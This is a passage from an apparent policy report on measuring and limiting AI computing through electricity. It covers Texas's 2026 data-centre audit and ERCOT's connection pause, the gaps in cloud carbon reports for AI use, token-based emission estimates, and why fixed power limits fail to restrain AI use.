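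Texas has asked developers for more information than the federal government has requested. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of new data centres applying to join the state's main grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what developers have to disclose, including each project's finances, owners, projected power and water use, and plans for on-site power plants. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, a standard connection contract that state regulators proposed in November would add data on water and energy use, with checks by the grid operator and the regulator's staff. None of these measures requires information about what the computers are doing.

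### What cloud carbon reports leave out

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer business customers tools that estimate the emissions from their cloud use. Llopis-Garcia compared the tools and found that, as of October 2026, none showed AI use by model. Amazon's console lists three services by name and groups the rest as "Other". Google lists two AI services separately, and one of Microsoft's two tools breaks emissions down to individual cloud resources. A customer that switches from a small model to a large one may therefore see its estimated emissions change without being able to tell why.

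Large companies in the EU need these figures for their own reports. Those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover must disclose emissions from their suppliers where the amounts are significant. Under revised standards that apply from 2027, they are asked to report cloud computing and data-centre services separately, where applicable.

Many companies either omit AI emissions or estimate them from what they spend, using an average for the whole computer services industry. Llopis-Garcia calculates that this spending method gives estimates 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as those based on physical energy use. It also gives the same result for the same spending on any model in any country, although emissions can differ 12-fold between classes of model and 9-fold between regions.

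Llopis-Garcia's alternative estimates emissions from the tokens on a customer's bill. For 50 developers using coding agents for a year, it gives 2.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with a leading one. Nobody has tested these estimates against metered energy. Any error in the provider's token count also affects them, so a customer cannot use its carbon report to check its bill independently.

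### Electricity as a hard limit

A power shortage can stop computers from running, whatever their owners are willing to pay. Texas has introduced two limits on electricity use to protect its grid. A grid connection works like a rate limit on a site's electricity, while an emergency cut is more like a hard cap that takes effect without warning to the software.

A Texas law passed in 2025 allows the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to disconnect data centres in an emergency. O'Donovan, in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*, traces the law to the winter storm of 2021, when blackouts left homes without heat while industrial sites kept running, and more than 200 people died.

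At 1 joule per token, the 100-megawatt site would lose up to 1.7 trillion tokens of output in a six-hour power cut. The operator might be able to send customers' requests to another region, but a training run would have to stop and restart from its last saved copy. A site with enough generators of its own could keep running. The cut would affect all of the site's users equally, because the grid operator cannot distinguish a hospital's requests from a developer's experiments.

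The connection limit took effect on 3 August 2026, when Abbott ordered the audit. ERCOT paused its first group study of large power users and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines that need 75 megawatts or more. Companies had asked to connect projects totalling 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The Texas grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

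Many of these projects will never be built. In September, ERCOT gave 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, a conditional place in its top tier and excluded 373 others, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from the study. If all 66.4 gigawatts went to AI data centres like the one above, they could produce about 4,600 trillion tokens a day, more than 30 times the figure that *Position* gives for China.

In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed in mid-November, which led to reports that Texas had lifted its freeze. But as of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had started approving connections again. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects and was due to report its findings on 10 December, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data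 centers*.

The pause could last longer for political reasons. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers agree on stricter rules. The dispute is about electricity prices, water, noise and grid reliability, and the audit applies equally to AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage. Even so, the pause has halted more planned AI computing than any AI-specific rule described so far.

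### Why an electricity limit leaks

A fixed limit on power allows more computation as computers become more efficient. *Position* reports an improvement from about 3.5 joules per token to 1.1, which would raise the 100-megawatt site's daily maximum from 2.0 to 6.3 trillion tokens without any extra electricity. This does no harm if the limit exists to protect the grid, but a government that wanted to restrain the use of AI would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would need the operators' efficiency figures to know by how much.

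Operators can also build elsewhere. The Texas order may not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to sites that run entirely on their own power plants, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Under draft state rules, though, a developer that leaves the connection queue would pay the utility's costs and recover only 20% of its remaining deposit. A company that already has sites in several states or countries can shift inference between them much more cheaply. A regulator would then see one site's power use fall without knowing where the work had gone.

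Finally, a site total does not show who used the electricity. A cloud company may rent the same building to dozens of customers and use part of it itself. A meter on each row of servers would help where one customer has the whole row, but not where customers share machines. An auditor could ask the provider for hourly token counts and check whether they rise and fall with the site's power. This check would reveal little on busy servers, where power barely changes with output.
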